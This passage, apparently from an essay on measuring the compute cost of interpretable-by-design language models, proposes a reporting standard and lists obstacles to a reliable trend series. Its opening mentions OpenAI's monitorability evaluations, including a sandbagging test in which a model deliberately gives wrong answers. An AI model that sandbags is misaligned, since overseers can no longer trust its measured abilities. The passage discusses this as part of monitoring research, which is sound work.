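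In a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately gives wrong answers, monitorability had appeared to drop late in one training run. Under the new rule, fewer than 10% of the questions qualified at that stage, which was too few for a reliable score, and the apparent drop was noise. OpenAI used the new rule for the results it added to the older cards, so a change in the rule won't be mistaken for a change in the models.

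Such a series could show whether reasoning is becoming easier or harder to monitor, but it doesn't measure the compute penalty. To measure that, OpenAI would have to compare each model with an equally capable but less monitorable one, as it did in its study of the monitorability tax.

### A minimum reporting standard

Most of the problems above come from missing information. For a later group to repeat or extend a measurement of k, a paper would need to report at least:

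- the complete recipes for the interpretable design and for two baselines, one that stays fixed and one that was the best public recipe on a stated date
- the training text, tokenizer and test text, which should be the same every year
- k at several budgets as a plain multiplier, with the baseline budget to which each value applies and a separate equal-compute sweep for each design
- the method of counting operations, including those on zero weights, and the hardware time
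- the tuning procedure, with equal effort for each design
- a readability score for both the interpretable model and its baseline, with the exact version of any model that did the grading
- the range of k over repeated runs
- the loss of every run, so that others can refit the curves.

Any group that changes the scoring method should also rescore older models, as OpenAI did, so developers have to keep those models available.

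Wang and colleagues meet much of this standard. They counted operations separately for each design and included attention, which takes up 29% of the training compute in their smallest diffusion model and 17% in an autoregressive model of the same size. They also published the loss of every model. But they ran each experiment only once, and they kept the learning rate from Nie's study to make the results comparable. A long series should instead repeat the same tuning procedure each year and let the settings change.

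A well-funded lab could afford the training. The whole study took about 136,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, but the baseline and one block-diffusion design together took only about 5,700. Tuning and readability tests would require additional computing time.

### Obstacles to a reliable series

A moving baseline should be the best ordinary recipe in existence, but leading companies keep their recipes secret. Academic researchers can compare an interpretable design only with the best public recipe, which underestimates k by a factor equal to the secret methods' advantage. If public methods are six months behind and software improves tenfold a year, that factor is about 3. A company could make the comparison internally, but outsiders couldn't check it.

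Publication is also selective. A company selling a design has little reason to report that the design needs 50 times as much compute, and researchers are more likely to write up ideas that worked. Published penalties could fall over time because more groups are trying and only the best results appear. Promising in advance to publish results, as OpenAI has done for its system cards, reduces this problem. However, OpenAI still chooses the tests, and its promise lapses if it stops relying on monitoring.

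The most basic difficulty is that pretraining now accounts for less of what a model can do. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists analyses that found that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, and that training models to reason improved some benchmark scores as much as the invention of the transformer did. Companies publish too little about the compute they use after pretraining for outsiders to estimate a trend.

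Total training compute is a poor guide to the capability of finished models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 86 times as much training compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which came out six months later and scores about the same on Epoch's index. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but even if it is far off, Grok 4 still used much more compute. Neither model is interpretable by design, so a k calculated from different companies' finished models could be far from 1 for reasons unrelated to interpretability.

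A controlled comparison would put the interpretable model and its baseline through the same later training and count all the compute. The interpretable model might gain less from that training, which would raise k. The training might also make the model harder to read, as instruction training did to Steerling-8B by one measure, so researchers would have to measure readability again on the version that people use.
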